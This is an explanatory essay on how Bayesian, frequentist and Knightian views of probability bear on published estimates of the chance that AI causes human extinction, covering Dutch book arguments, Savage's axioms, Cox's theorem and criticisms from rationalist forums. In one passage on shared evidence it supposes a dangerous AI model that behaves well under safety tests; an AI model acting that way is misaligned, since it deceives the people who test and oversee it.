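# Bayesian, frequentist and Knightian views of probability, and the dispute over numbers for AI catastrophe

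## What is being disputed when someone gives a probability of AI catastrophe?

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander put the chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100 at 20 per cent. Alexander and those who agree with him consider such a figure a useful report of what somebody believes, clearer than "fairly unlikely" and easier to compare with other people's beliefs. Others think the figure is invented, and in *The problem with P(doom)* the economist Tim Harford (2026) asked, with some sarcasm, why one should not "just make up a number".

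Harford was responding to a public dispute in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, had written on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* made clear that this was his personal view and not a company estimate. A Talking Points Memo writer replied in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* that people in Silicon Valley were putting probabilities on things for which they had no framework. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, calling 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but adding that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

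Some of the confusion is about the event rather than probability. Hubinger spoke of the next ten years. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) shortened that to four years, and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) uses "this decade" in its summary and "within the next decade" in its text. Deadlines matter a good deal, as forecasts reported by Harford show. AI systems making forecasts for a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050.

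A harder problem than specifying the event and the date is that human extinction can happen at most once, so there is no series of similar trials from which to count a frequency. Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about whether such an event can have a probability and, if it can, what kind of thing that probability would be.

### The mathematics that all sides accept

The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability its standard axioms in 1933, and the philosopher Alan Hájek sets them out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). Take the set of all possible outcomes and call it Ω. An event is a part of that set, and a function P gives each event a number, subject to three rules:

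1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
2. P(Ω) = 1, so that the whole range of outcomes gets probability 1.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both happen.

The probabilities that an event will happen and that it will not must add up to 1, and an event cannot be more probable than a wider event that includes it. So someone who gives a 20 per cent probability to AI causing human extinction before 2100 must give 80 per cent to that not happening, and at least 20 per cent to AI killing a tenth or more of humanity by then.

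The probability of A given B is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero. Writing the joint probability of a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E in both possible orders gives Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before E is taken into account. Suppose that one urn holds 400 white and 600 black balls, another holds 600 white and 400 black, and a fair coin decides which you get. The prior for the mostly black urn is 0.5. If you draw a white ball, the probability that you have the mostly black urn falls to (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5), which is 0.4. If you put the ball back and draw white again, it falls to about 0.31.

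Nobody in the dispute over AI objects to that calculation, because the prior came from the coin. AI catastrophe has no comparable source for a prior, and the probability axioms do not supply one. As Hájek notes, they fix only the starting values for the whole set of outcomes, which is 1, and the empty set, which is 0. A person who says 20 per cent and a person who says 0.001 per cent can therefore both satisfy the axioms.

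The agreement does not cover infinite lists of events. Kolmogorov extended the addition rule to them, but the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a leading advocate of probability as belief, rejected the extension, and frequencies in infinite sequences can violate it. An AI catastrophe either happens or does not, so it requires only the finite rule. The dispute over p(doom) is therefore about what P may stand for and what one may apply it to.

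### Belief, frequency and Knight's division

Alexander's sentence is easiest to understand if a probability is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. Subjective Bayesianism is the view that probabilities are credences and that they must meet only two requirements. A person's credences must be coherent, which means they agree with the axioms, and they must change with evidence so that, on learning E, the person's new credence in H equals the old P(H | E). Two people with different priors can look at the same facts and give different numbers without either making an error by this standard.

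Frequentism is the view that a probability is the long-run relative frequency of an outcome in repeated trials. To get a number for a new case, one assigns it to a reference class, a set of past cases, and uses the outcome's frequency in that set. A motor insurer might estimate a driver's chance of an accident from past accidents among drivers in the same city. The statistician Leonard Savage, a critic of the school of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson that shaped classical hypothesis testing, described it in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) as "insisting on long-run frequency as the basis of probability".

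Economists also use a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations in which we know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation or from statistics. He used "uncertainty", which later writers call Knightian uncertainty, for situations in which no such group can exist because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The distinction mainly sorts situations by whether a probability can be measured, rather than offering a theory of what probability is.

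Alexander uses two cases that show how the views differ. One is an urn with 400 white and 600 black balls. A Bayesian who knows the counts and has no reason to expect one ball over another will have a credence of 0.4 in drawing white. A frequentist also gets 0.4, because the share of white settles near that value over many draws if each ball is put back and the urn shaken. For Knight this is the purest form of risk, because one can calculate the probability before anyone draws a ball. But Bayesians and frequentists disagree about what the 0.4 applies to. A strict frequentist applies it to the series of draws and not to the next draw, which will simply be white or black. A Bayesian can also apply it to the next draw alone, as the credence of someone who hasn't yet seen the result.

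The other case is a human landing on Mars before 2050. Alexander's essay gives three probabilities for it: 45 per cent as an example of the sort of claim critics mock, 5 per cent from the imagined head of an expert inquiry, and 66 per cent as his own estimate. If a probability is a degree of belief, a coherent person could hold any of these, and would revise it if a rocket failed or a government doubled its space budget.

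A frequentist has no repeated trials to count, because the years to 2050 will happen only once, and a class with one member gives a frequency of 0 or 1. A figure in between requires a larger reference class, such as crewed missions that space agencies have announced, or large engineering projects with a deadline 25 years off. Each would probably give a different figure. Knight would class the Mars landing as uncertainty, though he would not have been surprised to hear someone put its probability at 66 per cent. He observed that people do express their estimates as fractions and act on them, but he denied that such a fraction has the same standing as the 0.4 of the urn.

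### Questions to put to any such number

These positions are easier to tell apart by their answers to three questions than by their names: what the probability is a property of, where the number comes from, and what would show it to be wrong.

| | Degree of belief | Long-run frequency | Knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Property of what?** | A person with certain evidence | A series of repeated trials | Risk: a group of like instances. Uncertainty: somebody's opinion |
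| **Where from?** | A prior, updated on evidence | Counting within a reference class | Risk: calculation or statistics. Uncertainty: judgement |
| **Wrong if?** | Strictly, only if incoherent; many Bayesians would add poor calibration | The frequency in further trials departs from it | Risk: further instances depart from it. Uncertainty: at best, the same person's other judgements turn out badly |

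Calibration, in the bottom row, is a property of a set of forecasts. The set is calibrated if, of all the events given probability x, a share x occurs. A single forecast of 20 per cent can be neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, and it is compatible with the event happening or not happening.

Forecasts of extinction are even harder to test. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring expert predictions, dealt with vague forecasts by making forecasters name a measurable outcome and a deadline, then waiting for the result. Harford points out that waiting is less satisfactory when the outcome is everyone's death. If AI has killed all humans by 2100, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it has not, Alexander will have given that result a probability of 0.80, and a rival who said 1 per cent will have given it 0.99. By Bayes' theorem, a judge who trusted the two equally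 beforehand should then favour the rival by only about 55 to 45, which is very little evidence from three-quarters of a century. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which Tetlock takes part, tries to get round this by also asking about much smaller AI disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People would survive to count these, and they may provide some evidence about the larger ones.

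### Meaningless, unwarranted, or unfit for policy

Someone who says "You can't put a number on that" may be making any of three objections, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

The most sweeping objection is that the number is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard von Mises, the mathematician who gave frequentism its most rigorous form, as writing that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". By that standard, Alexander's 20 per cent can be neither too high nor too low. But the objection applies equally to "one in a million" and to a sceptic's claim that the chance of extinction is negligible.

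Most critics of p(doom) make the milder claim that the number is meaningful but unjustified. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told readers of The Irish Times that predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless". The article compares nine forecasters who gave a 30.5 per cent chance to an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 with a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records, who helped to produce a figure of 0.38 per cent for extinction by the end of this century. The first figure covers a wider event and an extra hundred years, which must account for some of the eightyfold gap. The disagreement supports Véliz's suspicion that such figures carry more information about the forecasters than about the world, though if people may start from different priors, it does not by itself prove that anyone has reasoned badly. She also thinks the superforecasters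 are probably nearer the truth, so she must take the numbers to mean something.

Someone can also accept that a number is warranted but deny that governments should use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come near this position in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They largely agree with Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability for a unique event, and they do not object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to private decisions. But they argue that AI extinction has no usable reference class and no theory from which to deduce a probability, which leaves forecasters with "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also argue that a government must justify to people any restriction on what they may do, and that a stranger's hunch is not a justification. In Normal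 Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a repost from autumn 2026, they judge the current estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024.

So their case rests on both a lack of warrant for the number and a view of political legitimacy, and either could hold without the other. Even if 20 per cent is the right credence for someone with Alexander's evidence and priors, citizens with other priors might reasonably refuse to live under rules based on it. A sound number might also be unhelpful. Harford retells the story of planners at a mainframe manufacturer who forecast the world's demand for computing power. They could have been exactly right and still missed what mattered to the firm, which was whether customers would want that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

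These objections do not divide neatly by tradition. A political scientist writing in Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* distinguishes risk from uncertainty and classes existential threats as uncertainty, but still accepts percentages as long as everyone understands them as levels of subjective confidence and not as mathematical odds. Alexander is willing to give up the word "probability" and call his 20 per cent a "shmrobability", provided that people treat it exactly as they would a probability, including by acting on it. The two differ over whether a mere level of confidence can warrant that treatment, and subjective Bayesians have arguments meant to show that it can.

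## Why do subjective Bayesians hold that any proposition can have a probability?

De Finetti wrote in *On the Probability Concept* (1933) that everybody makes conjectures and relies on the probabilities of those conjectures to reason and to decide what to do. He did not expect any economist, statistician or financier to deny this. If he was right, people already hold degrees of belief about one-off events, even if they never express them as numbers. Subjective Bayesians still need to argue that a single number can measure each of those beliefs, and that the numbers must obey the axioms of probability.

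### Credences as betting prices

The oldest argument uses gambling. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey gave it in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and de Finetti reached it independently a few years later. His *La prévision* (1937) is the other source usually cited. Your credence in a proposition A is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and nothing if it is false. This method needs no series of trials, so A can be any claim whose truth or falsity will eventually be known.

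Now suppose that someone will pay 0.60 for a ticket on A and 0.60 for a ticket on not-A. If a bookmaker sells them both, the buyer spends 1.20 and exactly one ticket pays 1, so the buyer loses 0.20 whatever happens. Gamblers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Prices that are too low also guarantee a loss. Someone who values each ticket at 0.40 will sell the pair for 0.80 and then pay out 1, losing 0.20. Only prices that add up to 1 avoid both losses.

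The addition rule has a similar justification. Let A be "AI kills everyone before 2050" and B be "AI kills everyone between 2050 and 2100". Suppose somebody prices a ticket on A at 0.10, a ticket on B at 0.20, and a ticket on "A or B" at 0.40. The bookmaker buys the first two tickets from this person for a total of 0.30 and sells them the third for 0.40. The person's payout from the third ticket always equals what they owe on the first two, so they lose 0.10 whatever happens.

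In general, if a person's prices violate the axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses money however things turn out. This is the Dutch book theorem. Its converse is that if the prices obey the axioms, no such set exists, because by the person's own probabilities every bet at those prices has an expected gain of zero, and so does any finite collection of such bets. A collection that lost in every case would have an expected gain below zero.

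*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) describes arguments of this kind as having three premises. The second consists of the theorem and its converse, and the other two are philosophical. One connects credences to the prices a person ought to consider fair, and the other treats exposure to a guaranteed loss as a fault in the credences themselves. A critic can accept the mathematics and still reject either philosophical premise.

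A bookmaker can also make a Dutch book against someone who does not update by Bayes' theorem. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott 2008) gives an example equivalent to this one. Your credence in E is 0.20 and your credence in S given E is 0.50, but if you learned E, your credence in S would move to 0.60. A bookmaker who knows this sells you, for 0.02, a bet that pays 0.10 if E is true. He also buys from you, for 0.50, a ticket that pays 1 if S is true, on the condition that the sale is cancelled if E is false. If E is false, you lose 0.02. If E is true, you gain 0.08 on the first bet, but the bookmaker then sells you back the ticket for 0.60. You lose 0.10 on the ticket whether or not S is true, so your overall loss is again 0.02.

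Some philosophers distrust arguments that rest on money and prefer one that rests on accuracy. In this argument, the penalty for a credence is the square of its distance from the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. Whether or not A is true, credences of 0.60 in both A and not-A get a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, while credences of 0.50 in each get 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. So the incoherent pair is further from the truth in every case, and one can know that without knowing anything about A.

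### Savage's axioms

A betting price is an imperfect measure of belief, because people may dislike gambling or value a second thousand pounds less than the first. In *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), Ramsey replaced the psychological account in his earlier essay with one that treats the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

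In the first edition of his book, published in 1954, Savage took neither probability nor utility as given. He started from preferences between acts, where an act is anything that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. *Notes Savage Foundations of Statistics* lists his axioms, two of which matter most here:

- **Completeness** (with transitivity, the axiom P1). For any two acts f and g, the person considers f at least as good as g, or g at least as good as f, or both.
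- **The sure-thing principle** (P2). If two acts have the same consequences whenever an event E fails to happen, the preference between them must depend only on their consequences when E happens.

Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy without waiting for the result. The remaining axioms require, among other things, that which event one chooses to bet on does not depend on the size of the prize, and that one can divide the possibilities very finely, for example by adding a long run of coin tosses to any problem.

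If a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, then there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique apart from its zero and its unit, such that the person prefers f to g exactly when

Σ P(s) u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) u(g(s)),

with the sum running over the states s. (With infinitely many states an integral takes the place of the sum.) Mathematicians call this a representation theorem. The person need never have thought of a number.

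A subjective Bayesian can measure someone's credence that a certain government will fall this year by offering them a prize and a choice of two bets. They can win the prize either if the government falls or if a blind draw from an urn of 1,000 balls produces a red one. With one red ball in the urn they will probably bet on the government falling, and with 999 they will bet on the urn. Completeness implies that they have an answer for every number in between, and transitivity implies that they switch only once. If they switch at 200 red balls, their credence is 0.20. The method needs no statistics on governments, and the person never has to use the word "probability".

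The statistician Dennis Lindley argued that because Bayesian probability follows from axioms, non-Bayesians have a duty to point out which ones they cannot accept. *On rereading Savage* (2021) repeats the challenge but adds that few statisticians could meet it, because their training rarely covers the axioms, even in courses on Bayesian statistics.

Some people who do know the axioms question them. One reader of *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, wrote that Dutch book arguments cannot justify the sure-thing principle and doubted that rational choice requires it. Many people violate the principle when they know the odds of one bet but not of another, and these violations have mattered a good deal in economics.

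Another axiom, P3, is hard to apply to human extinction. It requires that someone who prefers one consequence to another keep that preference given any event they consider possible. Most people prefer £100 to nothing, but nobody has a use for £100 if AI has killed everyone. A person who considers extinction possible might therefore refuse to pay even a penny for a ticket that pays £100 if it happens, and someone who inferred their credence from that price would conclude that it was zero.

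A loan avoids this difficulty, at least in principle. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance to extinction in the next decade should be willing to borrow 100 now and promise to repay up to about 111 in ten years if anyone is alive to collect it, since 0.9 × 111 is roughly 100. A lender who puts the chance at 1 per cent should accept anything above about 101. In practice, the repayment would also depend on interest, the risk of default and the borrower's need for cash, so it would be a less exact measure of belief. But the example suggests that the difficulty comes from the form of the bet and doesn't show that there is no belief to measure.

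### Cox and the extension of logic

In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox derived the same axioms without using bets or preferences. Masrani's *The Credence Assumption* gives Cox's theorem in a form due to the philosopher Mark Colyvan, which has three assumptions. The first is that a degree of belief is a real number. The second is that the degree of belief in not-P depends only on the degree of belief in P. The third is that the degree of belief in "P and Q" depends only on the degree of belief in P given Q and the degree of belief in Q.

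Most of the work comes from a demand for consistency. Write F for the unknown rule that combines two degrees of belief into the degree for "P and Q". For three propositions, one can combine P and Q first and then add R, or combine Q and R first and then add P. Both must give the same result, so

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

If F is continuous and increases with each of its inputs, one can always rescale the degrees of belief so that the degree for "P and Q" is the degree for P given Q times the degree for Q, which is the product rule of probability. A similar requirement about negation leads, after another rescaling, to the rule that the degrees for P and not-P add up to 1. Cox therefore claims that one can convert any reasonable scale of belief into probabilities, much as one can convert odds of 1 to 4 into a probability of 0.20.

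The physicist E. T. Jaynes took this to mean that probability theory is logic extended to propositions that are neither certain nor impossible, and that no other extension is consistent. On that view, any proposition can have a probability, because logic applies to every proposition and its extension must too. *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* announced a new uniqueness theorem meant to strengthen Jaynes's case.

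Cox's theorem has a technical weakness, which is that its proof needs enough propositions for their degrees of belief to fill the scale without gaps. The roll of a single six-sided die does not provide enough. Mathematicians have repaired the theorem, but only by adding assumptions. Bayesians usually answer that a reasoner should be ready for any further proposition, including ones about a thousand extra dice. This is sensible, but it is a choice about how to set up the problem. Cox's first assumption, that a belief is a single number, has drawn much heavier criticism.

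### What coherence leaves open

Even if all these arguments succeed, they provide no basis for choosing between a person who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 0.01 per cent and one who gives it 90 per cent. Both can satisfy the axioms, and if they do, the converse Dutch book theorem implies that no bookmaker can build a set of bets certain to win money from either. If the first sold the second a ticket for 0.50 that pays 1 if the catastrophe happens, each would expect to profit.

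De Finetti often said that probability does not exist, meaning that it does not exist outside people's minds. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes Philip Dawid and Maria Carla Galavotti as saying that the slogan has encouraged a suspicion, particularly among physicists and forensic scientists, that subjectivism is an "anything goes" approach. The worry is understandable in forensic science, because a court wants to know how strongly the evidence points to the defendant, and a witness could be nearly certain of guilt before seeing any evidence and still have coherent probabilities.

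Coherence constrains how a person's probabilities fit together. Suppose somebody gives 0.80 to AI surpassing humans by 2100, 0.50 to people losing control of it if it does, and 0.25 to extinction if they lose control. Then they must give at least 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.10 to extinction. If they had been giving it 0.01, they must raise that figure or lower one of the others. Either change is consistent with the axioms.

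Evidence works in the same relative way, which is easiest to see if one writes Bayes' theorem with odds:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The odds of a hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. This is why a surprising prediction that comes true supports a hypothesis so strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the example of the 1919 solar eclipse, when astronomers saw starlight bend near the sun as Einstein had predicted. Hardly anyone would have expected that if his theory were false, so the likelihood ratio was large.

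Evidence that is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not triples a person's odds of catastrophe. A person with a prior of 1 per cent has odds of 1 to 99, which become 3 to 99, or a probability of about 2.9 per cent. A person with a prior of 20 per cent has odds of 1 to 4, which become 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. Both gave the same evidence the same weight, but the gap between their probabilities grew from 19 to about 40 percentage points. The person with a prior of 0.01 per cent would have reached only about 0.03 per cent.

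### How shared evidence brings opinions together

Subjective Bayesians reply that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. The table continues the example under two assumptions. Both people agree that each new piece of evidence is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and the pieces of evidence are independent of one another once one knows whether the hypothesis is true.

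| Pieces of evidence | Prior of 1% becomes | Prior of 20% becomes | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 19 |
| 1 | 2.9% | 42.9% | 40 |
| 3 | 21.4% | 87.1% | 66 |
| 5 | 71.1% | 98.4% | 27 |
| 8 | 98.5% | 99.9% | 1.4 |

The ratio between their odds stays at about 25 in every row, but it makes hardly any practical difference once both probabilities are close to 100 per cent.

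Several theorems generalise this. Savage proved a version for a finite list of hypotheses and repeated observations, and the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a broader one in 1962. Roughly, if two people agree about which events are impossible and keep observing the same endless stream of data, each is certain in advance that their forecasts of all future data will converge. Statisticians call this the merging of opinion. It is the best answer subjective Bayesians have to the charge that their view permits any opinion, because it shows how scientists who start with different opinions can come to agree.

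But the conditions are demanding. A person who gives the truth a prior of zero will never come to believe it, and one who gives it a tiny prior may take impractically long to do so. The convergence is also certain only according to the person's own prior. A related theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob guarantees that a Bayesian's beliefs converge to the truth except in a set of cases to which the Bayesian's own prior gives probability zero. *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian*, a recent post on LessWrong, quotes a statistics text saying that this set can be rather large in problems with infinitely many unknowns, and that Persi Diaconis and David Freedman found serious examples.

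For AI catastrophe, the bigger problem is a shortage of evidence that people interpret the same way. The two people in the table converge because they assign the same likelihood ratio to each piece of evidence, but people judging AI risk often do not. Suppose a new AI model passes every safety test. One observer thinks this result is three times as likely if AI will turn out to be safe, and so lowers their probability of catastrophe from 20 per cent to about 8. Another expects even a dangerous model to behave well under test, considers the result equally likely either way, and stays at 20. If the same situation occurred many times, the outcomes would gradually show whose likelihoods were better, but a one-off event provides no such record. The theorems do ensure that coherent people will eventually agree on whether AI killed everyone before 2100, but that may not happen until the outcome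 is known.

A Bayesian can reasonably point to what happens in the meantime, such as the smaller disasters that the Automatic AI Risks Outlook asks about. How much these help depends on how closely they bear on the large-scale catastrophe, which the two sides dispute.

### May someone decline to have a number?

Even a perfect defence of coherence would not show that every proposition has a probability. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) separates two core claims of Bayesian epistemology. "Precise Credences" is the claim that an agent has one exact number for each proposition about which she has an opinion. "Probabilism" is the claim that those numbers should obey the probability axioms. The Dutch book theorem supports Probabilism but assumes Precise Credences. Even Precise Credences does not require a number from someone who has no opinion on whether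 AI will kill everyone.

It is also not obvious that minds contain such numbers. *A Tale of Two Epistemologies?* observes that small children are comfortable with the ideas of belief and knowledge, whereas "credence" is a semi-technical notion that Bayesians coined and have struggled to analyse.

Masrani, who works on machine learning, calls Cox's premise that every belief is a real number the "credence assumption". He was responding to a claim that we must assign probabilities to propositions about the far future or be open to Dutch books. He argues that no law of nature requires anyone to make the assumption, and that everything written about the "laws of rationality" should carry the warning "provided you're willing to grant the credence assumption!" He quotes Kevin Van Horn, who wrote a guide to Cox's theorem, to show that under this assumption, for any two propositions, either one is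 more plausible than the other or they are exactly equally plausible.

Masrani overstates his case by treating Dutch book arguments as resting on Cox's theorem, since Ramsey and de Finetti made theirs well before Cox published. But they too assigned each proposition a single betting price, and Savage's completeness axiom similarly assumes that a person can rank any two options, counting ties, so the objection applies to all of them.

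One can test completeness with the urn. Someone may be unable to say whether AI extinction before 2100 is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from 1,000 when 137 are red. A Bayesian may suggest that they consider the two equally likely. If so, they should judge extinction less likely than the draw if 138 of the balls were red. Many people would still be unable to say at 138, and perhaps at 200. These people did not consider the two equally likely at 137. They had no comparison to offer, so completeness fails as a description of them. A defender of Savage can reply that completeness was always meant as a standard and not a description, but must then explain why a person ought to have a comparison.

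A person can avoid a sure loss without having a single probability for A. For example, they might buy the ticket on A only at 0.01 or less, sell it only at 0.30 or more, and decline all trades in between. They would then buy the ticket on not-A at up to 0.70 and sell it at 0.99 or more. They would spend at most 0.71 on a pair of tickets, one of which must pay 1, and receive at least 1.29 for selling such a pair, so the bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit. The person at 0.60 and 0.60 got into trouble because they accepted both bets, and the original argument requires people to take one side or the other at every price. A participant in the discussion of *Probability theory does not extend logic* likewise identified the single number as the point where rivals to probability theory depart from Cox, and mentioned Dempster–Shafer theory, which uses two numbers for each proposition.

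Bayesians reply that even someone who refuses to bet must still choose what to do. Suppose that a precaution costs 1 and would certainly prevent a loss of 50. Anyone who minimises expected cost should take the precaution if the chance of the loss is above 2 per cent and skip it if the chance is below. A government that skips it has acted as if the chance were 2 per cent or less, even if its ministers say that no number can be given. Refusing to state a figure hides this assumption from criticism.

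This reply is strong in practice, but it proves less than the Bayesian needs. The government's choice shows only whether its probability is above or below 2 per cent. The same government may make one choice that implies less than 2 per cent and another that implies more than 5 per cent, in which case it has no single credence. Savage's theorem derives an exact number only from complete and consistent preferences over every act one could describe, and nobody has such preferences. One can also choose as if one had a credence without having good grounds for it. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argues that an expected utility analysis is merely an argument that compares a decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. Sometimes the comparison is convincing, and sometimes another argument is better.

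Masrani's alternative owes a lot to the philosopher Karl Popper. Masrani uses decision theory for poker, but for important decisions he asks people for advice, thinks up new options and exposes them to criticism. A friend objected that without an explicit rule he could make up whatever suited him. Masrani answered that all ideas begin as inventions and that criticism removes the bad ones. He also complains that the supposed laws lead to paradoxes, such as a tiny credence in an infinite reward outweighing everything else. That paradox comes from combining credences with unlimited stakes, and one could avoid it by dropping the unlimited stakes rather than the credences.

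His positive advice is good as far as it goes, and Savage's framework does leave out the invention of new options. But the critics around the table will eventually have to decide whether the danger is great enough to justify the precaution. It is hard to see how they could discuss that without some idea of how likely the danger is, even one as rough as "well above 2 per cent".

### The ideal Bayesian under criticism

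Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, has long defended the stronger position that Bayesian updating is a law that all good reasoning approximates. The standard comparison is with the Carnot cycle, the most efficient heat engine physically possible. No engineer can build one, but it sets the limit on every real engine's efficiency. A passage in *nostalgebraist bayes a kinda sorta masterpost* uses this comparison to answer people who see Bayesian methods as one set of tools among many. We may be unable to compute the exact update, but the mathematics still describes the best one.

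*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* questions why coherence should be the measure of the best reasoning. It gives priority to reasoning that approaches the truth as data accumulate and to probabilities that are calibrated. If a programmer tested a statistical method on simulated data, where the right answer is known, and found that its "95 per cent" intervals contained that answer about 1 per cent of the time, the programmer would look for a bug, even if the intervals were coherent. They could well be coherent, because a coherent person with a badly misplaced prior fully expects to be calibrated.

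The author takes the complete class theorems more seriously. Under certain conditions, for every decision procedure there is a Bayesian one, or a limiting case of one, that does at least as well whatever the truth is. But that standard is easy to meet. A forecaster who always says 0.20 and ignores all data meets it, since nobody can beat that forecaster if 0.20 is exactly right.

Another LessWrong post, *vae's Shortform*, finds a similar gap in the claim that no other update can have a higher expected score. The expectation is calculated from the person's own prior, so somebody at 90 per cent and somebody at 0.01 per cent each expect to score best by reporting their own number. The result gives them both a reason to be honest, but no reason to think they are right.

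In the comments on the critical post, one Bayesian argued that if a coin is biased in an unknown direction, a Bayesian can give heads a probability of one half, while a frequentist can't give it any probability. The post's author replied that a frequentist method also leads to one half. If you must guess the coin's chance of heads and your penalty is the square of your error, the largest possible penalty for a guess of c is the larger of c² and (1 − c)², which is smallest when c is one half.

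Neither way of reaching 50 per cent works for AI. The Bayesian assigns one half because heads and tails are symmetrical, but survival and extinction are not. The worst-case rule would assign 50 per cent to any event about which we are ignorant. If we apply it separately to extinction by AI before 2050, extinction between 2050 and 2100, and neither, the probabilities of these three mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 150 per cent.

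Another commenter argued that calibration and similar properties are only proxies for what we want from a method, and that optimising for one of them will damage something else that matters. That is a fair warning about statistical practice, but it also applies to coherence, unless coherence is what we ultimately want, and the critics' examples suggest that it is not. The critics' preferred substitutes are also limited here, because methods that guarantee calibration rely on many comparable cases to do so.

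On vae's reading, Yudkowsky also holds that a person's prior knowledge and observations fully determine the most accurate beliefs. That would answer the "anything goes" charge, because at most one of the people who gave estimates of 0.01 and 90 per cent could have reasoned correctly from the same information. But this claim goes well beyond what Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage proved, and it requires a correct prior. The usual candidate is Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. The weights depend on the choice of programming language, and vae reports that Yudkowsky concedes that fully objective priors cannot be deduced from known principles.

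## How did the rationalist community make stating numbers a habit?

Rationalists state numerical probabilities for elections, self-driving cars, a possible move to Portland and the end of the world. This habit has roots in Bayesian theory, but the theory's coherence theorems concern how credences fit together and don't require anyone to report them. Yudkowsky, who taught the theory to much of the community, advised his readers against making numbers up, so the habit must have other roots too.

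### Probability as a law

Jaynes's textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* came out in 2003, five years after his death. Yudkowsky, who calls him "the late great Bayesian Master", passed on Jaynes's outlook in a long series of blog posts between 2007 and 2009, which rationalists call the Sequences.

In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky argues that probability is in the mind, using the example of a coin that is known to be biased, but not in which direction. The coin's long-run frequency of heads cannot be 0.5, but his Bayesian still gives heads a probability of 0.5, because the number describes what the Bayesian knows and not the coin. A robot that had watched the toss closely enough might say 0.9, and neither would be wrong about the "real probability", since there isn't one. If he is right, an event doesn't have to be repeatable to have a probability. Someone only has to be uncertain about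 it, as everyone is about what AI will do.

*Beautiful Probability*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, borrows an example from Jaynes. Two medical researchers each treat 100 patients and cure 70. One had decided beforehand to stop at 100. The other had staked his reputation on the treatment and planned to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60 per cent. Classical statistics may count only the first result as significant, because the second experiment could have ended with different data. Yudkowsky thinks it absurd that a researcher's private plans should affect the strength of the evidence. Under either plan, the probability of these results is proportional to θ⁷⁰(1 − θ)³⁰, where θ is the true cure rate, so they are about 8.7 times as likely if the true rate is 70 per cent as if it is 60 per cent.

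He explains the quarrel as one between people who think in tools, choosing whichever method suits the job, and people who think in laws. In his view, the laws also explain why the tools work. For example, ordinary linear regression gives the line that a Bayesian would consider most probable after assuming normally distributed errors and a uniform prior over the line's parameters.

A person can accept a law in this sense without being obliged to calculate. Engineers accept thermodynamics without trying to put a perfect engine in a car, and someone could accept Yudkowsky's law and still answer "probably not" when asked about extinction.

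### Yudkowsky's advice against made-up numbers

Yudkowsky drew much the same conclusion in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008). He argued that someone trying to catch a ball should not calculate a probability distribution over landing spots and update it at each glance, because the brain's built-in methods do better. Catching the ball matters more than being consistent, even though inconsistent answers about where it will land would leave the player open to a Dutch book.

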